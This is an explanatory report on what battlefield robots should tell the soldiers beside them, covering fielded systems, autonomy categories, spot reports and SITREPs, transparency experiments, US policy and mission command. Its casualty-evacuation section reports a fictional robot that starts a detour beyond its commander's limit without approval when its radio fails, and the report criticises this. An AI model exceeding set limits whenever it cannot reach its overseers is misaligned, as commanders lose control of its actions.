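# Brief reports from battlefield robots: why machines that fight beside people should explain themselves, and what the report should say

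## Robots in combat units and how soldiers report

Military robots are vehicles, aircraft and boats that armed forces operate with no one on board. Bomb-disposal teams have steered the simplest kind, small tracked machines, by remote control since the 1970s. Robots now do more between human instructions. An operator can give a ground robot a destination and leave its software to pick the route, steer round obstacles and flag vehicles in the camera picture. Armies call all ground robots uncrewed ground vehicles, whether a person or software drives them. The nearest equivalent in the air is the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction.

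A robot that chooses its own path will sometimes do things that nobody told it to do, and the soldiers near it must judge, often within seconds, whether to rely on what it has just done. There are three broad views of what it should tell them. The first is that the robot should give them its reasons. The second is that it should send only what could change their decision. The third relies mainly on good training beforehand and a full debrief afterwards. Judging between these views requires knowing what the machines already do and how soldiers report to one another.

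### What the machines do now

On 24 November 2026, the German company ARX Robotics announced that its Gereon, a medium-sized tracked ground robot, had become the first to feed data directly into ASGARD, the British Army's digital targeting network. Two Gereons had gone to Kenya with the Army's 4th Brigade for Exercise Haraka Storm. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* reports that they scouted ahead of the troops, watching approaches and supply routes and passing on what they detected. The UK Ministry of Defence says ASGARD gives personnel rapid targeting and decision support. In practice, according to Rozouvan in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*, AI in the network identifies targets, ranks them and suggests weapons for destroying them.

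The "10x" is ARX's own figure for the whole cycle from detection to strike, and it is hard to use as it stands. CHIP's *Robot znalazł cel, a AI przekazała go dalej. Wojskowi przyspieszyli atak 10-krotnie* (2026) pointed out that ARX had not said how it measured the figure, what the times were before and after, or which tasks the AI performed.

ARX Robotics gives a fuller account of the previous year's exercise in Kenya in *Unbemannte Systeme im Aufklärungs- & Wirkverbund* (2025). A Gereon robot stood up to 12 km from its operator and watched the route along which the British expected an attack. When enemy vehicles appeared, software on the robot classified the threat and sent a position and live video to the command post. The commander considered the video and a recommendation from a decision aid, and decided whether to attack. Soldiers launched an HX-2, a loitering munition (a drone that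 flies to the target area and destroys itself in the strike), only after that decision. The robot's cameras confirmed the hit, and the whole process took a few minutes.

Captain Nathan McCrae, whose anti-tank platoon used a Gereon in the 2025 exercise, told the British Army's magazine *Soldier* in "UGVs put to the test" that the platoon covered the robot in foliage and sent it up to 10 km forward. It took about 40 minutes to reach a good viewpoint, much less than a patrol on foot would need. McCrae said he would much rather send the robot into uncertain terrain than eight soldiers whose welfare was his responsibility. In Estonia earlier in 2026, the robot worked up to 20 km in front of the troops, according to a company statement in LB.ua's *ARX Robotics першою інтегрувала НРК у мережу виявлення цілей Asgard Британської армії* (2026). The robot is also used in the war in Ukraine, where Janes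 lists its jobs as supply, surveillance, carrying weapons and bringing back the wounded and the dead, including one evacuation that lasted 17 hours.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a trial that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in mid-October 2026. An operator received a tip about a simulated threat, with satellite pictures, and sent four ground vehicles to the area. One scouted ahead while three waited, then the three moved up to cover it. The group fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, and the last vehicle came over a ridge to check the result. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all movement and detection were autonomous, but that the vehicles did not fire until a human told them to. DARPA planned further tests for December, this time with serving soldiers.

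The pairing is closer in the air. Aerospace America (2026) reports a test by a US Air Force squadron at Eglin Air Force Base, in which an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 uncrewed aircraft against two opponents beyond visual range. The XQ-58s stood in for the collaborative combat aircraft that the Air Force is buying. A pilot can direct several of these aircraft at once by issuing intent-based commands, which set the task and leave the flying to software. Major Trent McMullen, who described the test, said that the software had to request permission before every simulated shot. Operators also confirm that a target is hostile and authorize the release of weapons. The flight was mainly meant to test how much a pilot can take in while flying one aircraft and directing others. Afterward, the team recommended ways for the cockpit to display what the software is doing and about to do.

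In all three cases a person still decides whether to fire, but the robot does the steering and much of the watching. That is why the robot's account of its own movements and detections matters so much to its human partners.

Many more soldiers will soon be in this position. In a memo of 1 October 2026, the Army told procurement officials to prioritize several kinds of autonomous system, including reconnaissance systems and robots that work alongside crewed vehicles, and to field them no later than fiscal 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon also plans a four-star command for autonomous warfare. Its target date for a first working capability is 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

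### Levels of autonomy

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons into three categories by how much an operator does in choosing and attacking a target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes these categories.

A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may still do much on its own. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link and detonate on impact without another command.

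An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can step in if something goes wrong. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones with an operator in this role.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." Ukrainian intelligence classified the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as such a weapon. Israel's Harpy drone arguably had this capability in the early 1990s, since it could find and destroy enemy radars on its own.

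The categories depend on how a force uses a weapon as much as on what the weapon can do. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must approve each attack by an Altius, so a drone that could run under supervision alone is used as a semi-autonomous one. The ground robots in African Lion 2026, an American exercise in Morocco, show the same difference between use and capability. In CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an operator uses a laptop to give the ULTRA, an armed ground vehicle, a destination, and it finds its own way there, but a person fires its machine gun by remote control. The maker's representative said that automating the gun would be technically possible.

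The division of control between humans and machines may change. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The White House has also ordered a review of the directive.

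The scale's more important limit for this report is that it covers only weapons, not a robot's driving. It excludes an unarmed scout that plans its own route for 10 km, even though that scout can lead a patrol into a minefield.

### How human units report

Armies have long used standard formats for status reports, which are short messages on what a unit is doing, what condition it is in and what has changed. Soldiers fill in a form line by line and read it over the radio to someone who writes the answers on the same form. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide* (1998), a standard format makes communication faster and more accurate and reduces confusion, which is especially important when units from several countries work together.

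The most relevant form for a scout is the spot report, an immediate report of something just observed, usually enemy activity. Spot reporting is a basic skill for soldiers at every level, and the US Army produced a short training video on it, Anderson's *SMCT* (2026), as recently as April 2026. The report's core is six items whose initials spell SALUTE. The table follows the version in the U.S. Army (2007) manual of report formats, whose spot report the Army revised in 2009.

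| Item | What the sender gives |
|---|---|
| Size | The number of people, vehicles and pieces of equipment, with military and civilian counted separately |
| Activity | What they are doing, for example attacking, defending, moving or standing still, and the direction |
| Location | A map grid reference for the activity |
| Unit | Who they are: regular forces, irregulars, civilians, an aid organization; if this is unclear, their uniforms and vehicle markings |
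| Time | When the sender observed them, as distinct from when the sender is reporting |
| Equipment | The type and number of weapons, vehicles, aircraft or mines, or a description if the sender cannot identify them |

The full spot report has eleven lines. Next to the name of the reporting unit, the sender states how the observation was made, whether with the naked eye, binoculars, a thermal sight or a drone. An assessment line near the end gives the apparent reason for the observed activity and any threat or opportunity it presents. The sender then describes his or her own response, such as attacking, withdrawing or continuing to observe. In an emergency, the manual allows a report with only the reporting unit, the time of the event, the place and the activity.

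The situation report, or SITREP, is the standard report a unit sends on its own status, at set times or on request. In the U.S. Army version, the commander gives the unit's present location, current activity and plans for the next 24 hours, an evaluation of its combat effectiveness, and any shortages of supplies and people. The commander must also report any deviation from plans reported earlier. An older Army manual, *Request and Report Formats*, limits the whole message to changes since the last report.

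Soldiers have shorter forms for reporting condition alone. A slant report gives what a unit has against what it should have, so "24 of 38" might mean 24 working tanks out of 38. Colour codes are even shorter. Green commonly means fit for the task, amber means able to carry on with some shortfalls, red means that shortfalls seriously limit what the unit can do, and black means out of action or out of supply. Units set their own thresholds, so amber is only informative to someone who knows the thresholds the sender's unit uses.

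Brevity codes serve the same purpose in spoken messages. They are single words with agreed meanings. A pilot who calls "Winchester" has no weapons left, and "bingo" means that only enough fuel remains to get home safely. A U.S. Marine Corps publication officially defines brevity codes as providing no security and serving only to shorten messages. Reconnaissance teams, however, restrict the distribution of their locally made codes and change them regularly.

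According to the U.S. Marine Corps guide, shorter transmissions raise a reconnaissance patrol's chance of survival, because an enemy can detect a radio signal and trace it to its source, and the patrol may be a long way from help. For the same reason, teams on the move do not normally keep up constant radio contact. Their commander sets windows for routine messages such as the SITREP and gives each team a list of priority criteria for what to report, based on what headquarters needs to know. The parent unit listens around the clock in case a team must call outside its window. All of this applies to robots too, because a robot's radio is as easy to trace as a soldier's. The patrol's priority criteria are the precursor of the robot's reporting trigger, a condition set in advance that obliges the machine to send a message.

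These formats record what happened and where well, but they leave very little room for why. The spot report's assessment line covers the enemy's reasons, while the sender's own actions go in the next line, with no prompt to justify them. The SITREP calls for deviations from the plan but does not require their cause. Other forms in the manual do include a line for reasons, such as the cause of an oil spill or why a temporary burial site is necessary.

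The manuals do not explain why tactical reports leave out the reason for an action, but it is probably because the receiver can usually work it out. A platoon leader who hears that a section has left the road and taken cover knows what normally makes a section do that, because they have been through the same drills. If the leader is unsure, they can call back and ask, and the Army has standard messages for requesting information and for replying. A leader cannot safely rely on either guessing or asking with a robot, because its software did not go through the same training, it can fail in ways that no soldier would, and it may have no means of answering a question.

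### A scout robot leaves the track

In a hypothetical case, eight soldiers are walking along a track through woods. An unarmed ground robot scouts ahead, with orders to keep to the track and pass a series of checkpoints. Near checkpoint 3, it turns off the track and enters the treeline without being told to. The patrol leader has seconds to decide whether to halt.

There are several ordinary explanations, and they all look the same from behind the robot. Its software may have classified something on the track as a mine. It may have detected vehicles further on and moved into cover, as Captain McCrae's platoon would have wanted. A fallen tree might be blocking the way. Or the robot may have lost its position fix, through a fault or enemy jamming, so that its software places the track 20 metres to the left of where it really is. If there is a mine, the patrol should stop at once. If the robot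 is merely lost, stopping needlessly leaves eight people standing near a track that an enemy may be watching.

A human scout who stepped off the track would raise a fist or say two words into a radio, and that would be enough. To decide what a robot should report in the same situation, it helps to separate four things its message might contain.

The first is its condition: battery, motors, sensors, radio link, and whether it has a reliable position. Existing formats handle this well, and a colour might be enough. Sometimes the leader needs no other information. If the robot reports that it has lost its position fix, the leader has a good reason not to read much into the turn.

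A robot can also report what it observed. A camera picture of disturbed soil on the track, with a grid reference and a time, provides the basic information for a spot report. The leader can check it, at least in principle, by looking at the picture or the ground.

The robot's software may infer a "probable mine" from an observation of "disturbed soil," and that inference can be wrong even when the observation is right. The inference would go in the assessment line of the Army's form. Soldiers know from experience how far to trust a particular corporal's ability to spot a mine. They can't tell how far to trust the software from a confidently worded label on a screen, so they need some comparable knowledge of its reliability.

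The last is why the robot acted, meaning what caused it to leave the track. Only this is an explanation in the strict sense, and the spot report has no line for it. It is also the easiest to confuse with the others. Suppose the message is "possible mine, checkpoint 3." Almost any patrol leader would assume that the robot turned off because of the mine. But the software might have flagged the soil and, independently, steered left because of a bad position fix. The message would be true, but the leader would be wrong about why the robot was in the trees, and might well follow it there as the safe way round.

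## The view that a robot should report its reasons

The patrol leader in the woods can't tell from watching the robot leave the track whether it has found a mine or lost its position. The case for reporting reasons begins with this problem.

A useful scout robot will often do something unexpected because its sensors cover ground that nobody in the patrol can see, but a faulty robot can also surprise the patrol. There is little point in sending a robot ahead if the leader always overrides it when it does something unexpected, but a leader who never does so will eventually act on a robot's error, much as American Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified. The leader can distinguish a sound action from a fault by the reason for it, so on this view the robot should report that reason.

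*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes five possible results when a machine acts and a person accepts or overrides the action. If the scout's turn is sound, the leader can accept it, which is proper use, or override it, which is disuse. If the turn is a fault, accepting it is misuse, while overriding and correcting it is a success. In the fifth case, the leader rightly overrides a fault but makes the wrong correction, which is easy to do when the leader knows that something is wrong but not what. For example, a leader who steers a lost robot back by the map on the control screen is relying on the same wrong position that sent it into the trees.

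The report also cites several earlier studies in which operators doubted what a machine was doing because they did not understand its state or reasons. When a machine does not explain its reasons, people may therefore reject its good actions as well as accept its bad ones.

Reasons are most valuable when the robot's software has failed to detect its own fault. If the software has registered the loss of its position fix, a status report is enough. But suppose enemy jamming has shifted the robot's calculated position by 20 metres and the software has accepted the false reading, so every condition light is green. If the robot reports "returning to track" as its reason for turning, the leader, who is standing on the track and watching the robot leave it, can see the fault at once without knowing anything about navigation software. The reason is useful, even though it rests on a mistake, because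 a person can compare it with the ground.

This works only if the stated reason actually caused the turn. A robot that reported a plausible reason unconnected to its steering would be worse than a silent one. A later section discusses whether machines can avoid this.

### The SAT model

The Army researchers proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as a way to put this argument into practice. An "agent" here is software or a robot that acts with some independence, and transparency is how far it lets its operator see its actions, reasons, forecasts and uncertainty.

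The model is based on a 1995 theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, which defines situation awareness as a person's knowledge of a changing environment and divides it into three levels. A driver on a motorway perceives brake lights ahead, understands that they mean a queue, and expects to have to stop. Each level depends on the one before it, so a driver who misses the lights cannot interpret them.

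Chen and colleagues asked what information a person would need to understand a machine at each of these levels. The table gives their answer, with an invented example of what the scout robot might report at each level after finding a possible mine.

| SAT level | What the machine shows | The scout near checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | Its current state, goal, intentions and proposed actions | Leaving the track to the right. Still heading for checkpoint 4. |
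| 2. Reasons | The reasoning behind those actions and the constraints on them | Disturbed soil on the track, possible mine. Ground to the left too steep. |
| 3. Predicted outcomes | What it projects will happen, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in both | Back on the track in about two minutes. Mine detection uncertain. Ground under the trees not checked. |

The 2014 model includes uncertainty at the third level, as part of the forecasts. In the scout's case, uncertainty about the reason matters just as much. "Possible mine" could be based on a clear picture of fresh digging or on a patch of shadow, and the leader would treat the two very differently.

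The researchers also drew on a recommendation by John Lee, who studies trust in automation, that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, along with the history of all three. For a scout, the purpose might be to find threats along a route, and the process is the method its software uses to recognize them. Performance includes where the method fails. The report's example is a vehicle that is unreliable in a certain kind of terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer.

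Unlike the levels in Endsley's theory, SAT's levels do not build on one another, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. This is a considerable concession, because it leaves out the level that contains the reasons.

It would be a bad trade in the woods if the robot were wrong about its position. The forecast "back on the track in two minutes" would come from the same false position as the turn, and would sound just as reassuring as when the robot is going round a mine. Forecasts help a person choose between plans when the machine's information about its surroundings is roughly right, but they do much less to reveal when it is wrong.

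Later work extended the model to two-way communication. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) argued that as machines change from tools into something more like teammates, people and machines each need information about the other. The patrol leader may have heard over the radio that engineers dug up the track that morning to lay a cable. The robot can't use that fact unless someone can enter it. A two-way link would make the robot's reason, "disturbed soil, possible mine", more useful, because it would prompt the leader to send the correction, and the robot could then return to the track.

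### How to display reasons and uncertainty

A machine can show its reasons in pictures instead of sentences. Chen and colleagues describe a display, proposed by Kilgore and Voshell, for an operator who must choose one of several uncrewed vehicles to send to a target. The vehicle that could get there soonest has the largest icon, and a vehicle without the right equipment has a fainter one. If the software passes over the closest vehicle because it lacks the right equipment, the operator can see why from its faint icon. Kilgore and Voshell also proposed showing fuel as a block of small squares, with a red line at the level where a vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would take the vehicle below the line, the squares for that plan turn red.

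A robot can show its plans just as simply. One prototype control screen for uncrewed vehicles shows a proposed route on the map as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the route. A patrol leader could read that line faster than a sentence describing the route.

The Army's own example comes from the Autonomous Squad Member, a project to develop a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and reports its reasons. Its designers wanted the robot to report gaps in its information as well as the basis for its actions. If it is about to cross an area and cannot work out where to find cover from enemy fire, it should notify the operator. This is probably the most useful kind of reason for a patrol leader, who may be able to fill the gap by looking at the ground.

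All of this gives the operator more to read. The researchers expected workload to rise with the amount of information on a display, although they thought software that does the forecasting and graphics that combine several items would offset some of the increase. But one design packed five kinds of evidence about risk and trust into a single icon using panels, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues thought that it had too many combinations to remember quickly, and that two icons with different meanings could look almost the same.

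Uncertainty is harder to show than a route or a fuel level, because people are poor at interpreting probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts failures from one in twenty to one in a hundred, but it looks small. Wording also affects decisions, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains. A leader told that there is a 90% chance the trees are clear might act differently from one told that there is a 10% chance they are mined, although the two figures are equivalent.

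Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays show the chance of mission success instead of the chance of failure. They also recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers, and special training in what the predictions mean. The advice about training is sound, but the advice about success is debatable when the danger is a mine, because the leader most needs to think about the small chance of failure.

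Some of the studies they review suggest that an honest indication of reliability can help more than an explanation. In a 2013 study of automated air traffic control, Bass and colleagues drew limits around each aircraft's projected speed and heading to show how uncertain those projections were. This worked better than giving the system's estimate as a single probability, with or without the logic behind it. Projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy further. Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information was, based on factors such as its age and the conditions in which a sensor had collected it. When the task was demanding, performance fell less for people with this aid than for people without it.

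Both results count against the view that the reason is always the most important thing to report. They do not contradict the case of the undetected fault, though, because software can only display the uncertainty it has calculated. A robot that has accepted a false position will show a narrow range around the wrong place.

### What the experiments found

Army researchers and their colleagues tested the model in three programmes, all using simulated robots. People's behaviour in these experiments deserves more weight than their reported trust in the machine, because trust is only worth having when the machine is reliable. Chen and colleagues argued in 2014 that if a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, people should trust it less. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the machine's reliability in each case.

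In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) asked 60 people to watch a simulated squad robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. The experiment compared four displays that gave different amounts of SAT information. With the fuller displays, people had better situation awareness of the robot and trusted it more. The researchers detected no difference in workload or in how usable people found the displays.

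The better awareness is a gain, especially for people who had a second job to do at the same time, as any patrol leader would. But it does not fully support the argument for reasons, because someone can accurately understand what a robot is doing and still fail to stop it when it is wrong. The higher trust is difficult to interpret without knowing whether the robot deserved it.

IMPACT, a Defense Department programme on planning software for controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once, provided a better test because the software was sometimes wrong. In an experiment that Mercado and colleagues published in *Human Factors* in 2016, the software offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. Every participant worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level gave basic information about the plans, the middle level added the reasoning, and the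 highest also added predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was the worse one because of outside information such as the commander's intent, a short statement of the mission's purpose, method and desired end state.

Participants performed better and trusted the software more as it became more transparent, while their workload and response times did not increase. This is good evidence for the view, since the participants had to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. But they were comparing two plans on a screen before anything had moved. A patrol leader has to judge a movement already under way, and laboratory studies of time pressure are more relevant to that.

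Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that the squad robot and IMPACT experiments consistently showed better performance with more transparency. The third programme, which used RoboLeader software as an intermediary between one person and several robots, does not fit that description.

In a RoboLeader experiment that Wright and colleagues published in 2016, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and keeping in touch with their command. RoboLeader suggested changes of route and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group of participants saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw a brief reason for each one, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the suggestions, the reasons and how old the information behind each reason was.

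People who saw the brief reason performed better than those who saw only the suggestions, and they were less likely to accept a bad suggestion. When the experimenters added the age of the information, performance fell again and over-reliance increased.

This is surprising, because the age of a report is relevant. An hour-old report of fog is a weaker reason to change route than a fresh one. The trouble was probably that participants had to work out what the age implied while watching a convoy. When people cannot process everything on a display, accepting the suggestion is the easiest thing to do. If that is right, the software should have marked the old reports as unreliable, as Rovira's colours did.

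The RoboLeader experiment provides the clearest evidence on reasons because it isolated the effect of a short reason. In the IMPACT experiment, the most different displays also differed in forecasts and uncertainty, so the benefit cannot be attributed to reasons alone. RoboLeader found that a short reason helped, but that the benefit could disappear after one more item of accurate, relevant information. This result supports designing robots to give reasons, but counts against having them give as much of their reasoning as possible.

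The 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues covered all three programmes and concluded that the SAT model remained effective for building shared understanding and calibrating trust. The IMPACT results support that conclusion, but the RoboLeader results support it less well. The model's developers helped write the paper, and largely the same circle of researchers ran the experiments, so independent tests would provide stronger evidence.

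The experiments are also about a decade old, and they used displays of symbols and short phrases that the researchers had designed in advance. A robot built in 2026 could have a language model that turns its planning data into full sentences and answers a soldier's questions. That might solve the problem of a leader being unable to ask a robot what it meant. It could equally produce the excess detail that hurt performance with RoboLeader, and these three experiments don't show which is more likely.

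### What US policy requires

The current published text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the word "explainable" but does not require weapons to explain themselves to their users. The directive covers the matter in two neighbouring paragraphs.

One of the directive's requirements concerns how manufacturers design hardware and software. It calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." "Explainable by" means that relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology, but the directive does not define who they are. An engineer who can explain how a targeting system works, months after the event and with its records at hand, would seem to satisfy the wording. The requirement is also a matter of degree, since the design need only be "appropriate" and consistent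 with the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by outsiders.

The other paragraph is meant to let operators make informed decisions about attacking targets. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by clearly indicating which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also "provide transparent feedback on system status" and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

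This is level 1 in SAT terms, because it entitles the operator to know what the system is doing and what condition it is in. The paragraph doesn't cover why the system has chosen a target or what it predicts will happen next. A weapon could comply fully and still leave its operator unable to tell whether an unexpected action was sound or a fault.

Before the military can field most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify a list of conditions, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent need. The list repeats the rule on feedback about status almost word for word but omits the wording on explainability. The closest item is a check against the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works in operation. This again concerns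 general knowledge of the system and does not specify what the system should report about a particular action.

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not require the unarmed scout in the woods to report even its status. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the rules on operator feedback could extend to targeting networks that take in reports from unarmed scouts, but probably not to the scouts' own driving.

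The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It is uncertain whether the new version will keep the two paragraphs.

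The memorandum requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not mention explanations. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. A rule that operators must receive feedback on status fits that definition, so it has a good chance of surviving. The word "explainable" has less support, although nothing in the memorandum requires the Pentagon to remove it.

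The same definition could support a stronger rule. Monitoring is only useful if the person doing it knows when to intervene. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates machines that start actions while humans watch, and according to NDTV, it also states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Unlike an operator who gives an order, one who only monitors has to learn from the machine why the action began, and a status display does not show this.

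Programme offices will have to carry out whatever the new text requires, and their record with existing guidance is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use.

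Ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The tenets are guidance in a memo and lack the force of a directive. But the office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Officials in the survey said better access to people who understood the guidelines would help them. Requiring robots to give useful reasons would take more of that expertise, because someone has to decide for each machine which reason a soldier can use and which details will get in the way.

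## The view that a robot should report only what could change a decision

In the RoboLeader experiment, people did better when they saw a short reason, but their performance dropped again when they also saw how old the information was. Designers therefore need a test for what to leave out. The second view is that a robot should report something only if it could change what the soldier does next. If the scout robot steers round a puddle and the patrol leader would walk on regardless, the robot should not report the puddle, even if it had a good reason to avoid it.

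### Mission command for machines

This view is modelled on mission command, in which a superior gives a subordinate the purpose and limits of a task and lets them choose the method. Mission command began in the Prussian Army about 150 years ago. NATO and many Western armies now say they follow it, though they practise it in quite different ways.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose extending mission command to robots. The commander states the intent, sets limits and names the events that the robot must report, and the robot works out the rest. This would replace "meaningful human control", under which a person watches a machine directly and can step in. Constant supervision requires a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack, and it limits a fast machine to the speed of its supervisor.

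Human headquarters already use reporting triggers of this kind. US commanders list their critical information requirements, the facts they need to decide in time. The list has one part on the enemy and another on friendly forces (NDU Press, 2024). A robot's triggers divide the same way, into what it finds and what happens to it.

Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by the staff who help train US joint headquarters, warns commanders that if they delegate a decision but still demand the information behind it, their subordinates have more to report and react more slowly. A patrol leader makes the same mistake by letting a robot choose its own path and then asking it to report every turn.

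In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed whether the principles of mission command apply to armed robots. He concluded that mutual trust does not, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative apply only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust, because a commander can have confidence in a robot but the robot cannot return it. They conclude that the other four do apply, with some qualifications. Their main support for this is a fictional story, which is weak evidence because a fictional robot can be made to behave as they argue it would. The story is more useful as a test of the robot's messages.

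### A casualty evacuation, message by message

A soldier lies unconscious after an attack. Anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, so the commander decides to send the casualty to surgery on an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, with estimates of time, exposure to the enemy, energy use and the chance of a breakdown. One is fast but crosses open ground, one follows a partly covered track, and one is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander chooses the covered track. This is a lot of information, but all of it bears on the choice of route.

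The order puts concealment before speed. The robot must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the expected travel time (six minutes on a two-hour journey), it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The order does not specify whether the robot must wait for an answer or what it should do if it cannot reach anyone, and both omissions turn out to matter.

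The robot replies with a back brief, in which a subordinate repeats an order as they have understood it. It confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints, so the commander knows it has registered the 5% limit. But the commander does not learn what level of exposure the robot treats as normal, or how it would behave if its radio failed. A robot can repeat a limit correctly and still apply it in a way the commander did not intend. Working through one awkward case aloud would be a better check than reciting the constraints.

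Even in this story, the robot sends periodic updates between triggers once it is under way. The trail is drier than expected and the robot raises a lot of dust, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey time, which is within its limit, but the robot still sends the message "reducing speed to maintain concealment with elevated signature", and the commander acknowledges it.

The commander learns from this message what the robot is doing and roughly why, but not that the cause is dust or how long the delay will be. The commander also can't tell whether "elevated signature" means that the robot has passed the exposure limit in the order. On a strict reading of the view, the robot should not have sent the message, because the commander had delegated this choice and was in the middle of a battle. If the robot did send something, "dust" would have been the most useful word,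 since the commander might be about to send other vehicles down the same trail.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The ways round it would add 7%, which is over the limit, so the robot sends a request. It reports that it needs a 7% detour to stay concealed, that the detour increases the risk of mechanical trouble and could affect its availability for later tasks, and that the casualty is stable. This is the best message in the story because the commander has a decision to make and learns both the drawbacks of the detour and the patient's condition, which determines how much a delay matters.

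The request leaves out the tree, probably rightly, because knowing what is blocking the track would rarely help the commander choose. It also leaves out any alternative to the detour, and leaves unclear whether the 7% includes the 2–3% already lost. If it doesn't, the total delay is nearly 10%, about twice what the order allowed.

The request fails to get through. The robot detects this and follows up with a message that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately to save time. It is partway round when the commander receives the message and approves the detour. The commander now knows that the robot started without approval, and why. But the approval means less than it would have earlier, because the robot can now only carry on or turn back. The commander would need to know how far the robot has gone to compare these options, and the robot has not reported it.

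Hepworth and colleagues present this as good judgement, the kind a commander would expect from a human subordinate who understood that the aim was to save a life. The choice is reasonable in the story but dangerous as a general rule, because a robot that may exceed its limits whenever it cannot reach its commander gains freedom each time an enemy jams the radio. The fault is in the order, and the commander could fix it by adding a sentence such as "If you get no reply within two minutes, you may add up to 10%."

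### When a message is worth sending

The 5% limit is the commander's advance guess at how large a delay would change the plan. It is a rough substitute for calculating what decision theorists call the value of information, a concept that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

The rule is to send a message if the expected gain from the better decision exceeds the loss from interrupting the receiver. Let V₀ be the expected result of what the receiver would do without the message, V₁ the expected result of what they would do with it, and C the loss from the interruption. The sender calculates V₀ and V₁ from what it knows, and sends the message if V₁ − V₀ > C.

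The patrol in the woods can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before the robot reports, there is a 5% chance of a tripwire on the next stretch of track. The robot detects 90% of tripwires and raises a false alarm on 10% of stretches without one. Walking into a tripwire counts as a loss of 100. Halting to check counts as a loss of 10 and prevents the harm.

Without a report, walking on has an expected loss of 5, from a 5% chance of losing 100. Halting has a loss of 10, so the leader should walk on. The table shows what changes when the robot has searched the stretch.

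| | The robot raises an alert | The robot finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| How often this happens | 14% of stretches | 86% of stretches |
| Chance of a tripwire | About 32% | About 0.6% |
| Expected loss from walking on | 32 | 0.6 |
| Loss from halting | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Halt | Walk on |

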